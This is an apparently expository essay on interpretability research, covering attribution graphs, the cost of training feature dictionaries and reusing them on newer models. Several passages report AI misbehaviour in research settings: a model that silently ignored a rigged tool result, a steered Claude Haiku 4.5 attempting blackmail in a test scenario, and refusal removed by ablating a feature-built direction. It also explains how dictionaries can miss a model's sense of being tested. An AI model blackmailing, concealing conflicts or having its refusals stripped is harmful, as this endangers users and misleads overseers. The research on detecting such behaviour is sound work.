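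Many of the failures occurred because the graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model moved information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of features on option B, but not how it had recognised the right date. They write that this gap made the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

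### Why this model?

Lindsey and colleagues say little about why they chose Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they call Anthropic's lightweight production model. They note that earlier researchers had studied many of the same behaviours, but say their own methods add insight in the context of a frontier model. This is a loose use of "frontier", since Claude 3.5 Haiku was never Anthropic's most capable model.

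Any further reasons must be inferred, and the most plausible is the model's size. Each CLT feature can write to every later layer, so a deeper model requires more weights per feature. Each graph also requires many backward passes through the model itself. Age probably wasn't a consideration at the start, since Anthropic announced Haiku on the same day as an updated version of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

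Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a month before publication. Switching to it would have meant training another cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and redoing the feature labels, feature groups and interventions for every case study. Long analyses have to stay on one model, because a team that restarted with every release would never finish.

Confidentiality may also have mattered. Ameisen and colleagues give layer numbers for their sample features from the research model, but for Haiku they give only "first layer", "mid-layer" and "final layer". They also estimate training costs for Google's open Gemma 2 models but not for Haiku. Anthropic apparently kept basic facts about Haiku private even after its release, and would have had more reason to do so with an unreleased model. But confidentiality can't explain why the team chose Haiku over other released Claude models.

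### What happened to the method afterwards

People outside Anthropic could use circuit tracing from May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free software library and a website, hosted by Neuronpedia, for exploring graphs. The first examples came from Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small open-weight models. Anthropic also released graphs it had not yet analysed and invited others to look for interesting circuits in them.

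Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the *circuit-tracer* library, which works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2b. After they suppressed its Texas features and strengthened its California features, "Sacramento" replaced "Austin" as the most likely answer, with a probability of 30%. So this mechanism isn't unique to Haiku. Hanna and colleagues say that labelling and grouping are still "highly manual processes".

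Anthropic's team turned to the missing attention patterns, and stayed with Haiku. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to break down an attention score, the number that determines how strongly one position draws on another. Leaving out bias and error terms, it is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

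Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to one attention head. With 200 active features at each position, one score has 40,000 such terms, which the software sorts by size.

With this method, Kamath and colleagues went back to the question about World War II and found that the relevant heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on option B. They confirmed this by moving that feature to the wrong options. However, error terms still hid much of how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Haiku was nine months old by then, and a newer model would have made the paper look more current, but using Haiku let them test hypotheses from the March study that they couldn't check at the time.

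The new method also required different dictionaries, because CLTs leave too many possible routes through the attention heads. The team switched to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at every layer. A change of method may therefore require researchers to train new dictionaries for the same model. Attention is still hard to explain in the wider field, too. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes another way to break down attention, on the premise that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

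By May 2026, Anthropic's researchers were using attribution graphs on a much larger and more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to check a finding from their natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that translates activations into text. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, to solve with a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

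The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The graph, built from SAE features, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the problem, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the NLA first to form a hypothesis, then more resource-intensive methods to test it. This order probably also saves human time, since a researcher who knows what to look for doesn't have to explore the whole graph. The team also used the NLA to repeat the rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6.

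### Can AI do the human part?

Anthropic can train dictionaries, calculate graphs and run interventions faster by using more chips. Labelling features, grouping them and choosing what to test depended on people in 2025, and more chips speed up this work only if AI models can do it.

Goel and colleagues tested a small part of this in an informal note in May 2026. They made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a prompt when it was suppressed. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A perfect score was 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. With the standard information about each feature (the texts that activate it and the words it promotes), Opus 4.7 scored 0.446, barely better than chance. When the researchers added information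 about which later features each feature feeds into, the score improved to 0.355.

That is a poor result, since reading a graph constantly requires this step. But the test was small, and Anthropic has released three newer Opus models since. The standard information may also have been inadequate, in which case a person would have struggled too. In another example from the note, several features related to desperation looked similar, but strengthening only one of them led Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt blackmail in a test scenario.

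AI agents have done better with tools that produce text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to an NLA found the root cause more often than those without. An NLA produces no features that need to be labeled or grouped, so the agent can start investigating right away. But its explanations often contain false details, so the researchers checked important findings by other means, including attribution graphs. AI has therefore taken over some of the human work, but mostly by using a tool other than attribution graphs. None of these studies describes an agent that analyzes an attribution graph and reaches a tested explanation on its own.

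## What it costs to train feature dictionaries for a new model

If training a feature dictionary for every newly pretrained model were expensive enough, the cost alone could explain the lag. Readers can estimate the cost from the sizes of the model and the dictionary.

### Counting the operations

Suppose a model has $L$ layers, each activation is a list of $d$ numbers, and a team wants $m$ features per layer. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a per-layer transcoder, each feature has one encoder direction and one decoder direction, both $d$ numbers long. Leaving out small terms such as biases, a set that covers every layer has this many parameters:

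$$P_{\text{set}} = 2dmL$$

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature still has one encoder direction, but it has a separate decoder direction for its own layer and for every later one. A first-layer feature therefore has $L$ decoder directions and a last-layer feature has one. The total is

$$P_{\text{CLT}} = dm\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to compute the output (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the parameter should change. Researchers usually estimate the cost of training language models in the same way, as *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes. The team also has to run the model over the training text to collect activations, at two operations per model parameter. For $T$ tokens, the total is

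$$C \approx 6\,P_{\text{dictionary}}\,T + 2\,P_{\text{model}}\,T$$

With 32,768 features per layer, or about a million in total, a per-layer set for an 8-billion-parameter model ($d$ = 4,096, $L$ = 32) has about 8.6 billion parameters, and a CLT has about 75 billion. Training the CLT on one billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and collecting the activations adds only 0.16 × 10²⁰. Pretraining the model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³. The CLT therefore takes about 0.06% as much compute as pretraining, and the per-layer set about 0.01%.

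The CLT is cheap here because it sees so little text. It has nine times as many parameters as the model but trains on one fifteen-thousandth as many tokens. The share rises in proportion to both the number of features and the number of tokens, and it can get large:

| Features per layer | Features in total | Tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 million | 1 billion | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.06% | 250 |
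| 327,680 | 10 million | 1 billion | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 0.6% | 2,500 |
| 32,768 | 1 million | 16 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1% | 4,000 |
| 937,500 | 30 million | 16 billion | 2.1 × 10²³ | 29% | 115,000 |

The last column assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, runs at half its maximum speed. The bottom row uses the feature and token counts of the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It shows that "under 0.1%" is true only of a small dictionary, but it isn't an estimate for Haiku, whose width and depth are not public.

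Training a CLT for a bigger model doesn't necessarily take a much larger share of pretraining compute. An ordinary transformer has roughly $12d^2L$ parameters, so if $m$ is always $c$ times $d$, the CLT has about $cL/24$ times as many parameters as the model, a ratio that depends only on the model's depth. With $c$ = 8, as in the example, and a hypothetical depth of 100 layers, the CLT would have 33 times as many parameters as the model, and training it on a billion tokens would take about 0.2% of the compute needed to pretrain the model on 15 trillion tokens.

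There is no natural stopping point for the number of features in a dictionary. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance trained CLTs of several sizes and found that doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. The team measured this only between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer, so the trend may not hold that far, but it suggests that training costs rise quickly with accuracy.

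### From operations to chip-hours

Ameisen and colleagues published two estimates of the compute needed to train CLTs on Google's Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. For the 9-billion-parameter model, training 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹. The formula above gives results about 5% higher in both cases, so it seems to include the same operations.

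These figures are estimates, but two groups have published timings. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used *CLT-Forge*, a free software library from academic researchers, to train a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT for Qwen3-8B, whose dimensions are close to those of the worked example, and reported the time per training step on 128 GPUs. If each step processes 8,192 tokens and the speed stays constant, the full run would take about 4.6 days with an ordinary method and 1.6 days with their faster one.

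| CLT | Features | Tokens | Hours by the formula | Hours reported or implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (Ameisen and colleagues, estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion | 220 | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Ameisen and colleagues, estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 4,000 | 3,844 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Draye and colleagues) | 1 million | 300 million | 20 | 136 |
| Qwen3-8B (Zhuo and colleagues), ordinary method | 1.2 million | 3.2 billion | 1,000 | 14,200 |
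| Qwen3-8B (Zhuo and colleagues), faster method | 1.2 million | 3.2 billion | 1,000 | 4,900 |

The timed runs took between five and fourteen times as many chip-hours as the formula predicts. Part of the difference may come from slower chips at ByteDance. A CLT also spends much of its time moving numbers rather than multiplying them, and an operation count leaves that time out. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT needs as much computing per chip as a set of per-layer transcoders, but in a model with L layers, it sends L times as much data between chips. Even at fourteen times the predicted chip-hours, the CLT in the worked example would take less than 1% of the chip time of pretraining.

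### The large public projects

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is the best-documented large project. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²², more than a hundred times as many as the small CLT in the example.

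Most of that difference comes from making a complete set for other people to use. The release has more than 400 SAEs, covering three places in every layer of two models and a few layers of a third, and over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Each SAE trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. At the reported speed, training one SAE with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens would take about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which were already old. A team that wanted to answer one question about a new model could train just a handful of SAEs.

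Gemma Scope 2 covered the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters in total. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five models, but full CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. For the three larger models, they trained crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but share features between layers, on only four layers. They don't explicitly give cost as the reason, but they describe multi-layer dictionaries as much more expensive to train. The number of parameters in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers.

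The most famous dictionaries for commercial models were large because of their number of features rather than the number of layers they covered. OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, for example, covered a single layer, according to Lieberum and colleagues. GPT-4's width isn't public, but if it were 10,000, the SAE would have 320 billion parameters, over four times as many as the example CLT that covers 32 layers.

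The Qwen Team (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of seven open-weight models for *Qwen-Scope*. By the formula, one set for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model, and the team released two such sets. Goodfire has worked on much larger models but covered less of each. It released two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 in *under the hood of a reasoning model*, and it reports collecting 3 billion activations in one night for its work on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Running a model of this size is therefore no longer an obstacle for a well-equipped company.

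### Costs that the formula leaves out

Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. In the worked example, each token produces an MLP input and an MLP output at 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or about 520 terabytes for a billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is slightly more than a petabyte). They calculate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again, so storage is worthwhile if a team plans to retrain its SAEs with different settings. But the disks have to be fast, since training one SAE for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 without delays required reading over a gibibyte per second.

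The activations also have to be in random order, because those from neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping this shuffle made their dictionaries significantly worse. Shuffling is trivial when the dataset fits on one machine, but it becomes a serious engineering problem with hundreds of terabytes spread across many machines. Anthropic used this example in a recruiting post for engineers, which argued that engineering would be one of the major bottlenecks to interpretability research. Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress this when hiring, but the storage figures make the claim believable.

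Most teams also have to train a dictionary more than once. With JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs and Google's SAEs, the team sets a sparsity penalty and finds out only at the end how many features are active. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features per token and got 452, and 41% of the features in that CLT had stopped responding to anything. They could improve the setting only by training again. If a team needs five runs to get a good dictionary, training costs five times what the formula gives, although the team can reuse the stored activations.

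Draye and colleagues call labelling millions of features a major bottleneck. Even when a language model writes the labels, the work can take as much computing power as training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 100 billion parameters reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each of the million features in the worked example. At two operations per parameter per token, labelling takes 4 × 10²⁰ operations, almost the same as training the CLT. Teams can avoid most of this computation by labelling only the features that turn up in their experiments.

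Long transcripts also produce too many feature activations to review easily. If 100 features are active per token, a 500-token reply produces 50,000 activations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates*, tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE, which would leave about 100 feature activations per turn. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the whole turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying a particular turn from a group of ten (74% accuracy against 95%) because they lose specific words and phrases.

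### New architectures and busy chips

The formula assumes that existing code will work on the new model, but it may not. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. This makes them fast for their size but harder to run efficiently. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* found that in matched training runs, models with 4, 16 and 32 experts took 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as ordinary ones for the same number of operations, as counted by the usual formula. These figures come from training small models, so they are only a rough guide to the GPU time needed to collect activations from a large one.

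For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire had to modify an inference server, the software that companies use to run large models for customers, so that it would also save activations. This presumably took more work than the single night of collection suggests, but much of it should be reusable for similar models. The Qwen Team used the same training pipeline for ordinary and mixture-of-experts models, and mainly adjusted it for mixture-of-experts models by adding wider SAEs, with up to 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. The team also had to handle quirks of particular models, which someone has to look for in each new model. In two of the older models, the first token of a text often produced enormous activations that could disrupt training, so the team filtered these out.

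Interpretability teams would most like to train a dictionary in the weeks before a launch, when the developer also needs chips to finish post-training, run safety tests and prepare to serve customers. Developers don't generally publish how they divide their chips, so the wait for interpretability jobs is unknown, but a two-day run could easily wait more than two days to start. The problem is more organisational than technical, and a company could solve it by reserving chips in advance.

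### Cheaper training

The biggest waste in ordinary training comes from multiplying by every feature's decoder directions when nearly all the features are off. Ameisen and colleagues had not fixed this in 2025, but estimated that doing so could reduce a CLT's operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 18 for a 36-layer model like Qwen3-8B. Zhuo and colleagues fixed it, and also changed how they split the decoder between chips so that less data had to move between them. Together, these changes made each training step 2.9 times faster. The speedup was far below 18, probably because the rest of the computation doesn't shrink in the same way.

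Their software can do this easily because it always keeps the 360 strongest features per token across all layers, which also removes the need to search for the right sparsity penalty. The resulting CLT left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.2% for the JumpReLU version with 452 features. Draye and colleagues use a similar shortcut with JumpReLU, switching to it once few enough features are active, which happened about a third of the way through their Llama run. They also compressed the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4, which introduced a 12.5% error in the stored values. McDougall and colleagues report that with sparse calculations, the number of operations for multi-layer dictionaries grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square, although the memory needed for the parameters still grows with the square.

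Another approach is to start a dictionary from one that is already trained instead of from random numbers. Neighbouring layers represent many of the same things, so Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, started some layers' SAEs from an adjacent layer's trained SAE. This reduced the total number of training steps by 42% when they copied from the layer before and 46% from the layer after, with about the same or better quality. They tested it only on Pythia-160M, a very small model with 12 layers. McDougall and colleagues built multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones on larger models, and say that this shortened training, but don't give a figure. Starting from an older model's dictionary could shorten training even more if enough of its features carry over.

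Some researchers are trying to train feature dictionaries on less text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B on about 50 million tokens, while Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion. The actual reduction is less than 80-fold, because the method first rescales the activations using statistics from 500 million tokens, all of which the team still has to run through the model. The result also covers only one layer of a model much smaller than frontier systems.

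The simplest way to reduce the cost is to train fewer dictionaries. For researchers who want features linked to a behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the SAEs trained at a few selected layers. Training dictionaries for four of the 32 layers in the worked example would cost an eighth as much as the full set, which was already cheap. Tracing a circuit from start to finish still requires dictionaries for every layer.

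Some of the money may also go toward relearning features that the model's neurons already capture. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found many features that were near-copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these accounted for more than half of all feature activations. The transcoders also learned features that the neurons lacked, especially for specific two-word phrases. But a team in a hurry could start with the neurons, which add no training cost.

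### Does computing power explain the lag?

The time needed to train feature dictionaries mostly doesn't explain the lag at a frontier laboratory. Even the 30-million-feature CLT in the bottom row of the first table would take about five days on 1,000 H100s. If the run were as inefficient as the slowest timing above, it would take almost ten weeks, a substantial part of a five-month lag. But a company that trains frontier models has many more chips than that, and using ten times as many would shorten the run to about a week. Anthropic had at least one dictionary for Claude Opus 4.6 by launch day, since Der, Kamath and Thompson mention that the model's system card used SAE features.

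Google's releases fit the same pattern. The first Gemma Scope came out within two months of Gemma 2, even though it involved 20 pebibytes of activations. The second took nine months, but its technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, three months before the announcement. If that date is right, much of the wait came after most of the training was done, when the team was presumably evaluating the dictionaries and preparing them for others to use.

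Cost probably has more influence on which tool a laboratory chooses. A single-layer SAE for a new model is cheap enough to train routinely, but a full CLT is expensive enough to need justification. Even Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance write that the computing required kept them from training larger CLTs. A laboratory could therefore have a dictionary ready on launch day and still lack the one it would need to repeat the circuit-tracing study.

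An academic group can manage small projects. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that its crosscoders, which compare different stages of one model's training, took 6 to 12 hours to train on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. But the CLT in Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would occupy a machine with eight H100s for 20 days under ideal conditions, and for over four months if it ran as far below the ideal as the Llama run did. The 30-million-feature CLT would take the same machine about 20 months, and the model would be out of date by then.

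The largest open models take too much memory for most independent researchers to run. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). At one byte per parameter, just loading it would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Goodfire uploaded databases of examples for each of its DeepSeek R1 features because most independent researchers couldn't run that model themselves.

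Academics usually study a smaller model or wait for a company to publish dictionaries for a larger one, rather than spend a year training their own. Neuronpedia lists ready-made sets for models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. The cost of computing therefore delays academic research indirectly. For example, a university group that wanted Google's dictionaries for Gemma 3 had to wait nine months to begin.

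## Experiments on carrying tools and findings over to a newer model

A research group that can't afford to train a dictionary for a new model might try reusing an old one. Experiments suggest this works fairly well if the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, but takes an extra translation step if the two were trained separately. Tools and findings can carry over independently. A team might reuse its tools and discover that the mechanisms have changed, or confirm an old finding with entirely new tools.

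### Old dictionaries on fine-tuned models

In 2024, researchers tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on three small open models, Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. They trained one SAE on each model's base version and another on its chat version, then swapped them. To test each swap, they replaced the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. In Mistral's chat version, the base model's SAE did almost as well as the chat model's own, and the Qwen results were similar. The swapped SAEs failed on a few unusually large activations, mostly at the start of a text. These made up less than 1% of the total, and the researchers left them out of the comparison.

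They then trained the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million activations from the chat version. This fixed the problem with large activations and produced an SAE about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, 160 times as much data. They didn't check whether its features were as easy to interpret. On Gemma 2B the swap failed altogether, because the weights of the two versions were unusually different.

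Another 2024 test used models fine-tuned for particular subjects. On a mathematics version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE explained 58% of the variance, down from 68% on the base model, and inserting it did hardly any extra damage to the model's predictions. On a coding version of Gemma 2B, the SAE's errors were more than eleven times as large as those from always predicting the average activation. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text is a quick check to make before reusing an SAE, and it could have predicted these results. The cosine similarity of the activations (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair.

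SAEs can also keep working after a model is compressed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports tests of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs on models with some of their weights removed. Removing half the weights from Gemma 3 1B raised the unexplained variance from 1.1% to 2.4% when researchers selected the weights using a method called Wanda, and to 7.7% when they removed the smallest weights.

### Familiar features in new roles

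An SAE can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well even though its feature labels have become misleading. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the base versions of six Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by switching from the base model to the chat model. The base-model SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models.

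The researchers then looked at the 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer, for which the base and chat activations pointed in clearly different directions. The old SAE could still reconstruct the chat model's activations on these tokens, but with different features. Of all the features active in either version, only 10–50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

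Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier researchers had found a single direction in the activations that controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 old features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, and did the same for the base model. Only five features were on both lists. When they combined the chat model's 64 features into an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the model, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. The same procedure with the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%.

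This is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses old features for new functions. A researcher who relied on labels from the base model would have had no reason to connect most of these features with refusal. The result is weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds little that is new. The combined direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real refusal direction, so it accounts for only about 26% of that direction (0.51 squared). Some of the rest may be spread over old features outside the top 64, but some could be new.

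Researchers can also keep the sparse autoencoder (SAE) fixed and adapt the model to it. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, added small trainable matrices to Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters so that the models would work better with an SAE inserted. After training on 15 million tokens, the matrices removed 30–55% of the extra prediction error that the SAE caused. The matrices changed only the layers after the SAE, so its readings stayed the same, and the method won't correct errors in an old SAE's readings of a new model. A safety team using this method would also be studying an altered copy rather than the model customers use.

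### Translating between separately trained models

When two models come from separate pretraining runs, researchers have to translate between their activation spaces. In their model-stitching paper, Chen and colleagues do this with affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant. If $h_A$ is an activation from a small model and $h_B$ is one from a larger model, the maps up and down are

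$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

The researchers run both models on the same text and adjust the maps until each model's translated activations are close to the other's real ones. They also penalise the maps if translating an activation to the other model and back changes it.

To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one translates an activation down, applies the SAE and translates the result back up. These steps combine into a single new SAE with the weights

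$$W'_{\text{enc}} = P_\downarrow W_{\text{enc}} \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}} P_\uparrow$$

and similarly adjusted constants. The translated SAE has the same features in the same order as the old one, so every old label comes with it, right or wrong.

Without further training, translated SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. For translation from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, Chen and colleagues report unexplained variance of 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so the translated SAE can detect features in only part of the larger model's activation space. Translating the 9B model's activations to the 2B model's space and back raised the 9B model's prediction loss by 13%, even without an SAE.

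A translated SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues transferred one from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and continued training it. It reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% fewer operations than an SAE trained from random weights, even counting those used to fit the maps. This saving depends on already having the small model's SAE. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more operations than it saved.

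Halving the compute needed for training would help a university group more than a frontier laboratory, where compute isn't the main cause of the lag. Keeping the old feature labels could save more time. Features that started from the translated SAE changed direction less during training than features that started from random weights. Many of the old labels may therefore still have fitted after training, but the team didn't test this.

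Chen and colleagues examined which features translate well between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly carried over. Among features that represent meanings, many translated well and many hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity to represent increasingly specific meanings. If so, the features most likely to be lost are also the ones that distinguish the larger model from the smaller one.

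### One interface for many models

Two 2026 projects tried to build a common space that new models can join later. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one list of features on four base models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to represent the same thing in all of them. Averaged over the models, the shared version explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs.

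To add a new model, the team trained an encoder and decoder for it and froze everything else. They compared this with two simpler methods. The table shows the variance each method explained as a fraction of that explained by an SAE trained for the new model alone.

| What researchers fit for the new model | Gemma 3 (held out) | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| A linear map to an existing model's space | 0.69 | 0.67 |
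| A decoder only | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| An encoder and a decoder | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Qwen3.5-2B is the harder test, because most of its layers use a different type of attention from the original four models. The method also worked on Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after the team had trained the shared dictionary, and did slightly better there than a dedicated SAE. But in one run, the team never used Qwen3.5-2B without the older models to select features during training. When they later selected features using Qwen3.5-2B alone, the method explained less than half as much as a dedicated SAE.

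A new encoder and decoder are the same size as an ordinary SAE with the same number of features, so Ognev and colleagues mainly save labelling work rather than training. The labels also need checking, because only about 11% of the shared dictionary's automatic labels clearly identified their feature in a given model, though this was no worse than for separate SAEs. Clear labels usually worked in the other models as well. Features' effects on model output were less consistent, and the team's scores for these effects had a correlation of only 0.48 between models. A label that correctly describes when a feature is active may therefore be a poor guide to how it affects the output.

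*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) describes a way to add a model with much less work. The shared space consists of ordinary activations with 3,072 numbers, and each model needs only two matrices, one to translate into the space and one to translate out. The researchers built the space with Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models and then added OLMo-2-7B, which took only about 10,000 matching text positions. They connected ten more models the same way, the largest with 14.8 billion parameters.

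Several kinds of tools then worked on OLMo without retraining. Probes for nine properties, such as toxicity and sentiment, averaged 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on the four original models (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Kim and colleagues also used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) that other researchers had trained for Qwen2.5-7B. They translated each model's activations into Qwen2.5-7B's space, had the NLA describe them, and checked whether a classifier could tell from the description which of nine types of text the model had read. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B itself and 84.9% for OLMo. This result is useful, but the test covers only whether the text's general subject is preserved in translation.

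However, the team chose models that were likely to work. Before building the space, they fitted a simple linear map from each candidate to a Llama model and tested whether it could match up activations from the same text. Every candidate scored either above 90% or below 5%, and the team dropped the low scorers. A researcher could therefore find out quickly whether a new model is compatible, but couldn't use this method if it wasn't.

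### Why new concepts slip through

A translated dictionary is most likely to fail on things the new model has learned that the old one hadn't, and these are often what a safety researcher wants to know about. Suppose the invented two-number model from the start, with its Texas and capital features, has a successor with three numbers. The first two work as before, and the third is large only when the model represents that it is being tested. On one prompt, the new model's activation is (2.6, 1.8, 2). The map down to the old space drops the third number. The old dictionary then gives a strength of 3 for Texas and 1 for capital, as it did for the old model, and the rebuilt activation is (2.6, 1.8, 0).

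The only sign of a test is in the reconstruction error, not in those feature strengths. The error makes up 4 of the activation's total squared length of 14, or 29%. But if only one token in a thousand has this third number, and the dictionary rebuilds all other tokens perfectly, the average error is about 0.04%, and the transfer looks almost flawless by the usual measure.

The same thing can happen if the two models have equally wide residual streams. The map then needn't drop anything, but the dictionary still has no feature for the new concept, so it will either leave the concept out or represent it with whichever old features happen to point in a similar direction.

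Some transfer methods even encourage this. When Kim and colleagues add a model, part of the training rewards matching the average of the older models' activations in the shared space. Another part rewards preserving the new model's own information, but the shared space can be too small to hold it all. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the shared space has 3,072, and translating them into that space and back preserved only 73% of their variance. Even so, accuracy at matching activations from the same text was over 99%. The probes' average score was also high, even though their score for detecting bias was only 0.853 on OLMo, compared with at least 0.956 on each of the original models.

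### Searching for what is new

The simplest check is to look at the prompts on which the old dictionary does worst. All dictionaries leave errors, so the researcher should compare the dictionary's errors on the two models for the same text. A prompt with a low error on the old model and a high error on the new one may involve something new. If the researcher already suspects a particular behaviour, they can find the direction that separates prompts with and without it, and measure how much of that direction the old features can account for, as Galichin and colleagues did for refusal.

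Crosscoders can find differences that nobody suspected. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one list of features from two models at once. For each piece of text, it combines the activations of both models into a single set of feature strengths, from which separate decoders rebuild each model's activation. Feature $i$ therefore has a direction $d_i^A$ in model A and another, $d_i^B$, in model B. Their lengths show how much each model uses it:

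$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 means that only model A uses the feature, and a value near 0.5 means that both do.

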